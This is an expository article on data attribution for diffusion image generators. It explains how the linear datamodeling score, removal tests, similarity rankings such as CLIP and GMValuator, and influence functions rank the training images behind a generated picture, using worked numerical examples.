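# Gradient-based data attribution and similarity heuristics on image generation models

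## Diffusion models, data attribution and how attribution is tested

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. For an image generator, this usually means taking one generated picture, called the query image, and ranking the training pictures by how much each influenced it. Artists and photographers want attribution so that they can be credited or paid when a model trained on their work produces something saleable. Developers want to use it to find mislabelled, private or harmful images in training sets too large to check by hand.

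Researchers rank training images using two families of scores. Similarity scores compare the query image with each training image, either pixel by pixel or through an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network uses to represent an image's content. Gradient-based scores use the generator itself to estimate how each training image changed its internal settings. The two families often produce different rankings. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) ranked a set of artworks both ways. The top 2 percent by similarity in CLIP, a widely used embedding network, and the top 2 percent by a leading gradient method shared only about 14 percent of their images. Anyone paying artists based on such a ranking would pay largely different people depending on the method, so it matters which ranking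 is right and how that can be tested.

### Training and sampling a diffusion model

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The attribution studies build on the method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

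Training starts from an image $x$ and a ladder of noise levels, the timesteps, numbered from 1 to $T$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 of them. To bring $x$ to timestep $t$, the training program draws a noise image $\epsilon$, in which every pixel value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. At timestep 1 it is 0.9999, and nobody could tell the noised picture from the original. At timestep 1,000 it is about 0.00004, which leaves noise and practically nothing else. The network receives the noised image together with the number $t$, and outputs a guess at the noise. The diffusion loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over noise levels:

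$$L(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The loss subtracts this prediction from the true noise, and the double bars with the exponent square every entry of the difference and add up the squares. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over timesteps, all equally likely, and over draws of the noise. A low loss on an image means that the network denoises it well. The loss is also a rough stand-in for the probability that the model assigns to the image, which takes too much computation to calculate directly.

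The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, written $\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta)$, is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on $x$ would change if that parameter rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The network that Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on small photographs in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* has 35.7 million parameters, so its gradient has 35.7 million entries. At each training step, the program draws a few images, a timestep and some noise for each, computes the gradient, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Journey, Not the Destination* that a training image affects the course of training only through the gradient of the loss on that image. Many attribution methods therefore start from gradients.

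To generate a picture, the program begins with pure noise $x_T$ and counts down from $t=T$ to $t=1$, each time replacing the current image by a slightly cleaner one:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The bracket subtracts a portion of the predicted noise. The factor $\alpha_t$ is the noise schedule's value for this step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all values up to $t$. The term $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength; the last step adds none. Later samplers take fewer steps (50 in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues), and some add no fresh noise. In many models, the network also takes a text prompt as input.

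All the random draws come from a seed, a number that starts the random number generator, so the same model with the same seed gives the same picture. Georgiev and colleagues observed that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data also tend to give similar pictures from the same seed. One of the main tests of attribution depends on this similarity.

### Two meanings of "this image mattered"

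Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, gave the definition of an attribution method that later work on diffusion models took over. Write $S$ for a training set of $N$ images and $q$ for the query image. An attribution method is a function

$$\tau(q,S) = (\tau_1,\tau_2,\ldots,\tau_N)$$

that returns one real number per training image, positive or negative, as a measure of that image's importance to the query. The definition is very permissive. A function that returned random numbers would satisfy it. What makes a method good or bad depends on what "importance" means, and there are two quite different candidates.

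A training image's influence can be defined by resemblance or counterfactually. Under the first definition, a training image mattered if it looks like the query image. Under the second, it mattered if the model would have behaved differently without it in training. An image can meet the first definition but not the second. Suppose a training set holds twenty nearly identical photographs of one lighthouse, and the model generates a picture of that lighthouse. All twenty resemble the query, but if we delete any one of them and retrain, the new model will draw much the same lighthouse because the remaining nineteen supply almost the same information.

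The opposite mismatch may also occur, where a training image closely resembles an output but counts against it. Georgiev and colleagues examined training images with negative estimated influence, which steer generation away from the query image. Toward the end of the denoising process, these images looked more and more like the query image, although one would expect them to look nothing like it. Their explanation is that once the model has settled on a horse, the training images that can still change the result are other horses, such as those of a different colour. The influences were estimated with a gradient method, so the finding is only suggestive.

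Most research treats the counterfactual meaning as the ground truth. Park and colleagues argue that judging the top-ranked images by eye is subjective and unreliable, and that an attribution method is useful insofar as it predicts how a model trained on different data would behave. The uses of attribution mostly support their view. An engineer who deletes images to stop a model from imitating a style needs to know what effect the deletion will have, and a list of similar pictures does not show this. An experiment can also settle whether a counterfactual claim is correct. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes counterfactual metrics as widely accepted, and even proponents of similarity use them. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares image patches without using the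 generator, and evaluates it against retrained models.

The choice is less obvious for some purposes than this consensus suggests. A photographer who asks whether a model has copied her picture is asking about resemblance. And if photographers were paid according to the effect of deleting each image on its own, each of the twenty lighthouse photographers would receive almost nothing, which is odd because the lighthouse came from their pictures collectively.

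The plainest way to measure counterfactual influence is leave-one-out. Let $f(q;\theta(S))$ be some number that describes how the model trained on $S$ behaves on the query image. For diffusion models the usual choice is the diffusion loss on $q$. The leave-one-out influence of training image $i$ is

$$f\big(q;\theta(S)\big) - f\big(q;\theta(S\setminus\{i\})\big)$$

where $S\setminus\{i\}$ is the training set without image $i$. Measuring this for every image takes one full training run per image plus one for the complete set. Zheng and colleagues dismissed it as intractable even at the small scale of their experiments.

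That scale is small because every serious test involves retraining. The same few datasets therefore come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 pixels square; CIFAR-2 is a subset of 5,000 cars and horses.
- CelebA consists of celebrities' faces, of which Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 at 64 pixels square.
- ArtBench has 60,000 artworks in ten styles, 50,000 of them for training; ArtBench-2 takes 5,000 training images from post-impressionism and ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), and ArtBench-5 takes 12,500 from five styles.

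For ArtBench, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by training a small set of added parameters on the artworks. Retraining repeats only this fine-tuning, so the experiments measure what an artwork adds to a model that has already learned from a vast collection of other pictures, presumably including paintings in the same styles.

### The linear datamodeling score

Since nobody can afford to retrain once per image, Park and colleagues proposed a test that needs far fewer runs. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks whether attribution scores predict the behaviour of models trained on random parts of the data. The tester draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\ldots,S_M$ of the training set, typically half its size, trains a model on each, and measures the output $f$ on the query image. For each subset she also forms a prediction by adding up the scores of the images in it. The LDS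 is the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q) = \rho\left(\Big\{f\big(q;\theta(S_m)\big)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(q,S)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M}\right)$$

The symbol $\rho$ denotes Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the ranks agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The reported figure is the average over many query images.

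A toy case makes this concrete. Let the training set be four images, A, B, C and D, with scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, and let the output be on a scale where higher means that the model handles the query image better. The tester trains on four subsets of two images each:

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Rank | Measured output | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
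| A, C | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| B, D | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/\big(M(M^2-1)\big)$, with $d$ the differences in rank. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The scores put the best and the worst subset in the right place and swapped the two in the middle. Only order counts. The large measured gap between the last two subsets plays no part in the result. (When the output is the diffusion loss, lower is better, so the tester has to flip the sign of one list for agreement to come out positive.)

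In the main diffusion benchmark, Zheng and colleagues drew 64 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained three models on each, 192 in all. To measure the loss on one query image, they ran each model at all 1,000 timesteps, with three noise draws per timestep. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also used 64 half-size subsets for diffusion models, with 500 generated query images. This much computation is manageable because the same retrained models can be reused for every query image and attribution method. Unlike ordinary diffusion models, the generators in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) are designed so that their parts can be recombined to give the exact model for any subset of data sources, without retraining.

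Papers usually report the LDS as a percentage, and the values for diffusion models look low to a newcomer. They can be converted into how often the summed scores correctly predict which of two models, trained on different random subsets, has the higher output. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, an LDS of 10 percent means being right about 53 times in 100, where chance would give 50. An LDS of 25 percent means about 58, and an LDS of 60 percent about 71. A method at 10 percent therefore detects a real signal but is of little use for any single decision, and even a method at 60 percent gets more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. The normality assumption looks reasonable. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) tested its consequences for the LDS in 220 settings, with classifiers and language models, and found discrepancies below 0.006 (*Efficient and Accurate Causal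 Validation of Training Data Attribution*).

A low LDS can result from randomness in training as well as from a poor attribution method. Two runs on the same subset with different seeds produce different outputs, and no attribution score can predict that part of the variation. Vary and colleagues calculated how much this lowers the measured correlation. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in the output due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let $R$ be the number of seeds averaged per subset. The measured correlation is then the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and a close approximation for rank correlation. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random halves of the data, they found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43, meaning the seed caused over three times as much variance as the choice of half. At that ratio, with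 three seeds per subset, a true correlation of 60 percent would be measured as 41 percent. For two language models the ratio was much smaller, at 0.19 and 0.39. Vary and colleagues did not measure any diffusion models, so it is unclear how far the published diffusion scores fall short of the true ones.

The shrinkage depends on the benchmark and hardly at all on the method being tested, so comparing two methods within one benchmark is fairly safe. It is not safe to compare scores from different papers, because the number of seeds alone can change the score. Using too few subsets also shrinks the score toward zero, but with 64 subsets and a true LDS of 25 percent, the formula from Vary and colleagues gives a shortfall of only about 0.4 points.

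The seed ratio also matters for leave-one-out. If swapping half of a training set changes a classifier's output less than changing the seed does, the effect of removing a single image must be very hard to detect without averaging over very many runs.

The choice of output also matters. Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion loss with simpler quantities, such as the squared size of the predicted noise. With these outputs, every version of their scores that they tried came out between −0.5 and 0.6 percent. They tentatively suggest that no sum over training images approximates such outputs well.

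That explanation points to an assumption in the LDS, that a group's importance is the sum of its members' importances. The test predicts the output for a subset by adding up its members' scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it by arguing that nearly all attribution methods are additive, either explicitly or through the approximation they use. It still limits what the test can reveal. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that quite different rules for how subsets affect a model can share the same individual scores, and therefore the same additive predictions, so a test of those scores alone cannot tell the rules apart. The assumption fails for some groups, such as the twenty lighthouses.

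### The removal test

The removal test is closer to what most people mean when they say an image mattered. The tester generates a query image, deletes the training images that a method ranks highest for it, retrains from scratch, and generates again from the same seed. Because diffusion models trained on similar data produce similar images from the same seed, a large change suggests that the deleted images were important. Serrà and colleagues deleted a random 40 percent of the training data and retrained, and the new model's images were still very close to the old ones.

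Random deletion is also the natural control, since removing any large block of data may change a model somewhat. Zheng and colleagues removed the top 1,000 images, a fifth of the training set for CIFAR-2, and compared the result with removing 1,000 at random. They measured the change over 60 generated images using pixel distance and CLIP similarity. If a horse moves slightly to the left, pixel distance rises sharply, but CLIP similarity barely changes. A ranking built on CLIP similarity may also have an advantage when CLIP measures the outcome, which would make the test partly circular.

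Georgiev and colleagues used a second version that compares distributions instead of single pictures. They deleted 200, 500 or 1,000 top-ranked images, retrained, and used the new model only for timesteps 400 to 300 of generation and the original model for the rest. From each partly generated picture, they generated 5,000 completions with and without the substitution and measured the distance between the two sets. This tests whether the deleted images mattered at a particular stage of generation.

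The removal test takes a lot of compute because every query image and every method needs its own retrained model. Serrà and colleagues reduce this by handling twenty query images at once. They delete the top 2 percent of training images for each, up to 40 percent of the data, and retrain once. Six rounds give them 120 pairs of pictures per method. They report the probability that a picture regenerated after random deletion stays closer to its original than one regenerated after the method's deletions. A value of 0.5 means that the method does no better than chance, and 1 means complete separation. Because the twenty queries share a retrained model, a picture may change because of images deleted for the other nineteen. The random control accounts for the loss of that much data, but not for the loss of nineteen other specifically chosen groups. Serrà and colleagues found that most methods'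 top lists for different query images overlapped by only a few percent, so these methods were at least not scoring well by deleting the same few crucial images every time.

Serrà and colleagues reject the LDS altogether because they think it has too many known problems. They consider removal followed by retraining the only reliable test for diffusion models. Vary and colleagues, by contrast, call the LDS a standard metric and try to reduce the computation it needs. Georgiev and colleagues treat the two tests as complementary, which seems more reasonable. A random half of the training set still contains about half of any method's top 1,000 images, so the LDS measures how well scores predict the effect of mild, scattered changes, and it uses the whole ranking. The removal test uses only the images above the cut-off and measures the effect of one extreme change. A method could therefore do well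 on one test and poorly on the other. The removal test is more relevant for somebody who means to delete the images at the top of a list.

### Recovering a known exemplar

Both tests require too much computation for a generator trained on billions of images. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) added a training image instead of removing some. They briefly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a chosen picture, the exemplar, then generated new images with prompts that called for the exemplar's subject. The exemplar influenced those images by construction. An attribution method passes if, given one of the new images, it ranks the exemplar above other pictures from the original training data.

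Fine-tuning took about six minutes per model, so Wang and colleagues could make more than 18,000 models and over four million images, a scale that would not have been feasible with retraining. Some models learned a single object, such as one particular cat, and others learned an artistic style from seven or eight pictures on average. Wang and colleagues used prompts that put the cat in new situations or showed it as a watercolour or a tattoo, so that simply matching pixels would not be enough.

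Wang and colleagues call this ground truth noisy, because the rest of the training data also shaped every generated image and the test does not identify which parts did. The test also measures an unusual kind of influence. An image on which a model has just been fine-tuned affects its output far more than one image among billions seen in ordinary training, though Wang and colleagues did find that embeddings tuned on their data carried over to models fine-tuned on 100 to 1,000 unrelated images. They also discarded object categories for which the fine-tuned models failed to reproduce the exemplar faithfully. This was sensible, but it left only exemplars whose influence is visible. A method that looks only for resemblance can therefore do well on this test, and its success would reveal little about training images whose influence is not visible.

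## Ranking training images by similarity

To look for resemblance, one needs a number for how alike two images are, and the simplest one comes straight from the pixels. Write the query image $q$ and a training image $x_i$ each as one long list of pixel values. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine similarity divides this sum by the sizes of both lists, where the size $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries:

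$$s_{\text{dot}} = q\cdot x_i = \sum_p q_p\,x_{i,p} \qquad\qquad s_{\cos} = \frac{q\cdot x_i}{\|q\|\,\|x_i\|}$$

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when one image is a brighter or darker version of the other. Zheng and colleagues tested both scores. On ArtBench, they computed them from the compressed encodings that Stable Diffusion works with rather than from pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so comparing a query with all 50,000 training images takes about 154 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in under a second.

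The two formulas can disagree. Take images of three grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the query be (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). Image A is the same picture at half the brightness, and image B is a featureless pale patch:

| Training image | Pixels | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.08 | 0.93 |

The dot product ranks B first because large pixel values make large products. The cosine divides out overall brightness and ranks A first, though B still scores 0.93 despite being blank. The result also depends on the scale used for pixel values. Ho and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1, and on that scale the dot products become 0.52 for A and −0.48 for B, so A ranks first under both formulas.

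### Embeddings and gradients

Embedding similarity applies the same cosine to the output of a separate network $E$:

$$s_{\text{emb}} = \cos\big(E(q),\,E(x_i)\big)$$

Similarity rankings usually use embeddings from CLIP. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so two images have similar embeddings roughly when similar captions would suit them. The ranking program runs CLIP once on every training image and stores each embedding, which is a few hundred numbers. Each new query then requires one more run and a dot product with each stored embedding. Other networks can replace CLIP. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used the image encoder of a network that answers questions about pictures for an experiment on faces, and Wang and colleagues tuned embeddings specifically for attribution.

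Gradient similarity is the only one of these scores that uses the generator. It compares the gradients of the diffusion loss on the two images:

$$s_{\text{grad}} = \cos\big(P^\top\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta),\ P^\top\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Zheng and colleagues computed each image's gradient by adding noise to the image at 10 or 100 evenly spaced timesteps, with one noise draw per timestep, and averaging the resulting gradients. Multiplying by the random matrix $P$ shrinks each gradient from 35.7 million entries to 32,768 while roughly preserving dot products. At four bytes per entry, this reduces the storage needed for the gradients of the CIFAR-10 training set from about 7 terabytes to 6.6 gigabytes. Computing time is harder to reduce. At 100 timesteps, 50,000 images require 5 million gradient computations, half as many as it took to train the model.

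What this buys is a link to training. Suppose the program takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on image $x_i$. To a first approximation, the loss on the query changes as follows:

$$L\big(q;\ \theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta)\big) \approx L(q;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)$$

A training step on $x_i$ makes the model better at denoising the query if the dot product of the gradients is positive, and worse if it is negative. The cosine keeps this sign but discards the sizes of the gradients, so an image that would move the parameters a long way can score the same as one that would barely move them.

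### GMValuator

The scores above rank training images for one query. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GMValuator*, used similarity to divide credit for a whole batch of generated images. The procedure uses only the images and works the same way for any generator.

For each generated image $y_j$, the program first draws up a shortlist of training images with nearby CLIP embeddings. An exhaustive search would be slow, so it cuts every embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry in a small codebook, which makes approximate distances very quick to compute. In a test on handwritten digits, this took 0.25 seconds per generated image, compared with 13.75 seconds for exhaustive search. The program then measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between $y_j$ and each shortlisted image $x_i$ more carefully, using LPIPS or DreamSim, two networks designed to reflect how similar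 people find two pictures. It keeps the $k$ nearest, a set called $P_j$. Another network grades the quality of the generated image with a number $g_j$ between 0 and 1. The credit that $x_i$ receives for $y_j$ is

$$V_{ij} = g_j\,\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\in P_j} e^{-d_{lj}}}\quad\text{if } x_i\in P_j,\qquad V_{ij}=0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the value of $x_i$ is the sum of its credits over all the generated images. The fraction is a softmax, which turns distances into positive shares that add up to 1.

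If three neighbours lie at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from an image of perfect quality, their shares are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, a surprisingly even split when the last is three times as far away as the first. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes the shares to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The formula has no setting to control this, even though the scale of a perceptual distance is largely arbitrary. LPIPS and DreamSim distances mostly fall between 0 and 1, where no neighbour can receive more than 2.7 times the credit of another. In practice, an image's share therefore depends much more on whether it makes the shortlist than on where it ranks within it.

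Yang and colleagues added the quality grade because the plain softmax shares add up to 1 even when the generated image is a blurry failure, so training images that look nothing like it would still split the full credit. Grading reduces the credit for failures. It does not help with a sharp, original picture that resembles nothing in the training set, because the nearest training images still split the full amount.

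### Some hard cases

Shifting an image by a few pixels can make pixel similarity pick the wrong match. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cut a 28-by-28 window from each CIFAR-10 training picture, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and searched for the nearest original. The shifted pictures looked almost unchanged, but in one example a two-pixel shift retrieved the wrong picture. Theis and colleagues add that such errors become more likely as the dataset grows. Mirror images are even harder to match by pixels. Zheng and colleagues, like many developers, randomly flipped pictures left to right during training, so their models could learn to produce a mirrored training photograph, which a pixel score would probably miss. CLIP similarity should handle both changes well, because neither affects the caption much.

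A large, bright background causes a different error. For example, a 100-pixel greyscale query might show a small mid-grey object (10 pixels at 0.5) on a white background. A blank white page has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with this query, while the same object on black has a similarity of 0.16. Rescaling pixel values to the range −1 to 1 makes the error worse, because the same object on black then scores −1, the lowest possible value.

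Results on real pictures are similar. Yang and colleagues generated celebrity faces and found the five training images nearest to each one. Of these images, 64 percent matched the generated face's gender when ranked by pixel distance, and 99 percent when ranked by DreamSim. They also report high agreement on hats and eyeglasses for both distances, but most celebrities in the dataset wear neither, so randomly chosen images would usually match too.

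Gradient similarity may be less sensitive to backgrounds. A pixel contributes to the gradient in proportion to the network's error in predicting the noise there, and a flat white area is easy to denoise. This argument rests only on the formula and would need testing.

If the query is a watercolour of a cat and the training set contains a photograph of the same cat, their pixels have little in common. An embedding does better, since "cat" belongs in both captions. Yang and colleagues compared distances on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, by using them to reorder shortlists made with CLIP. In CLIP's own order, 56 percent of the top 30 images belonged to the same class as the generated image. Reordering by pixel distance lowered this to 42 percent, while reordering by DreamSim raised it to 77 percent.

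The right score is less clear when two images share a style but not a subject. CLIP may place a woodblock print of a wave closer to a photograph of the sea than to a woodblock print of an actor, because the two prints would have quite different captions. CLIP similarity combines subject and style in a single number, so the user cannot measure either one separately. This is a serious drawback for an artist who wants credit for a style. Gradient similarity might have an advantage on ArtBench, where Zheng and colleagues took gradients only for the fine-tuned parameters and used training prompts that named only the style.

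### Why nearby images might matter

None of this shows that resemblance has anything to do with influence. The best argument that it does starts from what a perfect denoiser would do. Given a noised image $x_t$ and a finite training set, the guess at the clean image that minimises the diffusion loss is a weighted average of the training images. Zhao and colleagues give the weights:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_k\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}$$

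Each training image pulls the output toward itself, and nearer images pull harder by an amount that depends on the noise level. Suppose the squared distances from $x_t$ to two training images (with pixel values scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$) are 1 and 2. The nearer image has 148 times the weight of the other when $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.1, near the end of generation, but only 1.7 times when it is 0.9, near the beginning.

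For a perfect denoiser, nearness to the current noised image determines a training image's influence. It is less certain that nearness to the finished image is a good substitute. The early steps settle the composition, and at that stage distant images have almost as much influence as near ones. A training image could therefore affect the layout of a scene without resembling the finished image.

The last premise, that real models behave like the perfect denoiser, is not literally true. As the noise falls to zero, the weight on one training image approaches 1, so the perfect denoiser can only reproduce its training images. A model that generates new images must therefore depart from the formula. This means the argument works best for near-copies, where it is rarely needed because people mostly argue about the sources of new images. Zhao and colleagues try to repair the argument by comparing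 small patches instead of whole images.

Yang and colleagues argue instead from the goal of training, which is a generator whose outputs follow roughly the same distribution as its training data. They define the true contributors as the subset of training images from which an ideal generator would reproduce the given outputs. They then prove that if a chosen set of training images has a similar distribution of attributes to the outputs, a classifier trained on the true contributors will do nearly as well on the chosen set. The theorem covers only attributes, so it doesn't show how deleting the chosen images from the training data would affect the outputs. Two sets of red-haired faces can have the same distribution of attributes without sharing any photographs, and the model may have learned from only one of them.

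Yang and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10's aeroplane images into two groups, trained a generator on one group, and scored both groups with GMValuator. The average value was 1.63 for the training group and 0.32 for the other. With a diffusion model, the averages were 0.37 and 0.03. They used a map of the image embeddings to make the split, apparently so that the groups would not overlap. If so, the groups contained different-looking aeroplanes from the start, and any generator trained on one group would produce pictures resembling that group. The results would be impressive if the groups had been random halves.

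A fairer comparison needs real images that the model never trained on. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) proposes measuring how far generated images lie from their nearest training images, and doing the same for held-out real images. If the generated images are closer on average, the model is copying. If not, they are no closer to the training set than new photographs of the same kind of thing would be. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a dataset gets denser. With four times as many training images as held-out ones, generated images will tend to lie closer to the training set than to the held-out set, even if the model has copied nothing.

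### Why resemblance can mislead

The most obvious objection to pixel and embedding similarity is that they produce the same ranking for every model trained on the data. For a given query image, the ranking doesn't depend on the generator's size or how many times it trained on each picture. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They reply that its scores held up across a variety of architectures and training regimes, and infer that models trained on the same data generalise in a shared way. They also suggest a broader notion of attribution based on "perceived similarity", which would apply equally to a picture by a human artist.

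The first reply is partly convincing. Georgiev and colleagues found that separately trained models generate similar images from the same seed, which supports it. The LDS also averages over several training runs, so it mostly measures what those models have in common. The second reply shifts from counterfactual influence back to resemblance.

The sign of a similarity score also doesn't distinguish helpful training images from harmful ones. A negative pixel cosine means only that two images are unlike each other, and GMValuator's credits are never negative. If harmful images often look like the query, as Georgiev and colleagues' results suggest, a similarity ranking puts some of them near the top when they belong at the bottom. The lack of negative scores doesn't lower the LDS by itself, because all the random subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every score raises every subset's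 sum equally and leaves the order unchanged.

Similarity scores also don't account for redundancy, because they compare each training image with the query separately. The twenty lighthouse photographs would all score highly. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. It can help in a removal test, because a tester who sees all twenty at the top of the list will delete them all, and then the lighthouse may disappear. GMValuator handles duplicates a little better, because twenty equally distant copies split the credit if they all fit on the shortlist. But a unique photograph at the same distance gets no more credit than each copy, even though it may be the only one whose deletion would matter. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that duplicates have already been removed from the training set.

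The first two objections do not apply to gradient similarity. Its scores change with the model's parameters, and a negative score means that a training step on the image would make the model worse at denoising the query. The sign reflects only the effect on the diffusion loss. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) warn in *SurrogateSHAP* that attributions based on this loss can be misaligned with qualities such as aesthetics or diversity, which training does not directly optimise. Despite gradient similarity's advantages, Zheng and colleagues measured a lower LDS for it than for raw-pixel similarity on CIFAR-2.

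The redundancy objection applies equally to gradient similarity. Near-identical photographs have near-identical gradients, so all twenty lighthouse photographs again score highly. To correct for this, a method has to account for the gradients of the other training images when it scores each one.

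## Influence functions

Influence functions make this correction using the curvature of the training loss. They estimate the leave-one-out effect of every training image from a single trained model. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to image classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

### The derivation

Leave-one-out retraining either includes an image or excludes it, and a yes-or-no choice has no derivative. Koh and Liang therefore give the image $x_i$ a small extra weight $w$. If $\bar L(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $N$ training images, the optimal parameters become a function of that weight:

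$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta\ \big\{\bar L(\theta) + w\,L(x_i;\theta)\big\}$$

Setting $w=0$ gives ordinary training. At $w=-1/N$, the extra term cancels the image's share of the average, which amounts to deleting the image. Influence functions estimate the effect of this deletion by finding how fast $\hat\theta$ changes with $w$ at $w=0$ and extrapolating linearly to $w=-1/N$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the weight:

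$$\nabla\bar L\big(\hat\theta(w)\big) + w\,\nabla L\big(x_i;\hat\theta(w)\big) = 0$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $w$ and set $w$ to 0. The first term gives $H\,d\hat\theta/dw$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\bar L$. The second term gives the image's own gradient, since the rest of its derivative still contains the factor $w$ and vanishes. Solving for the rate of change gives

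$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw}\bigg|_{w=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_i;\hat\theta)$$

An output $f$ on the query image changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters. Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the predicted effect of deleting the image:

$$f\big(q;\theta(S\setminus\{i\})\big) - f\big(q;\theta(S)\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_i;\hat\theta)$$

When $f$ is the diffusion loss on the query, a positive value predicts that the model would denoise the query worse without the image, so the image helped. (The leave-one-out influence has the opposite sign, because it subtracts in the other order.)

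Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

### What the inverse Hessian does

Removing an image pushes the optimum in the direction of that image's gradient. The more steeply the other images' losses would rise in that direction, the higher the curvature and the less the optimum moves. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this by dividing the push in each direction by the curvature in that direction.

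A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose that, of 100 training images, 95 each have a target value for the first parameter and 5 each have one for the second. The loss on an image is half the squared distance between its target and the corresponding parameter. The curvature of the average loss is then 0.95 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. The output on the query rises by 1 when either parameter rises by 1, so its gradient is (1, 1). Image A is in the larger group, and its target is 3 below the optimal value of the first parameter. Image B is in the smaller group, and its target is 1 below the optimal value of the second.

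| Image | Gradient | Plain gradient product | With inverse Hessian | Predicted change on removal | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 0.95 = 3.16 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The plain product ranks A first, but retraining shows that B matters about eight times as much. This is because 94 other images still constrain the first parameter when A is removed, while only four still constrain the second when B is removed. Similarly, if the twenty lighthouse photographs alone determine some direction in parameter space, the curvature in that direction is twenty times what one photograph would produce, so each gets a twentieth of the score that a lone photograph with the same gradient would get.

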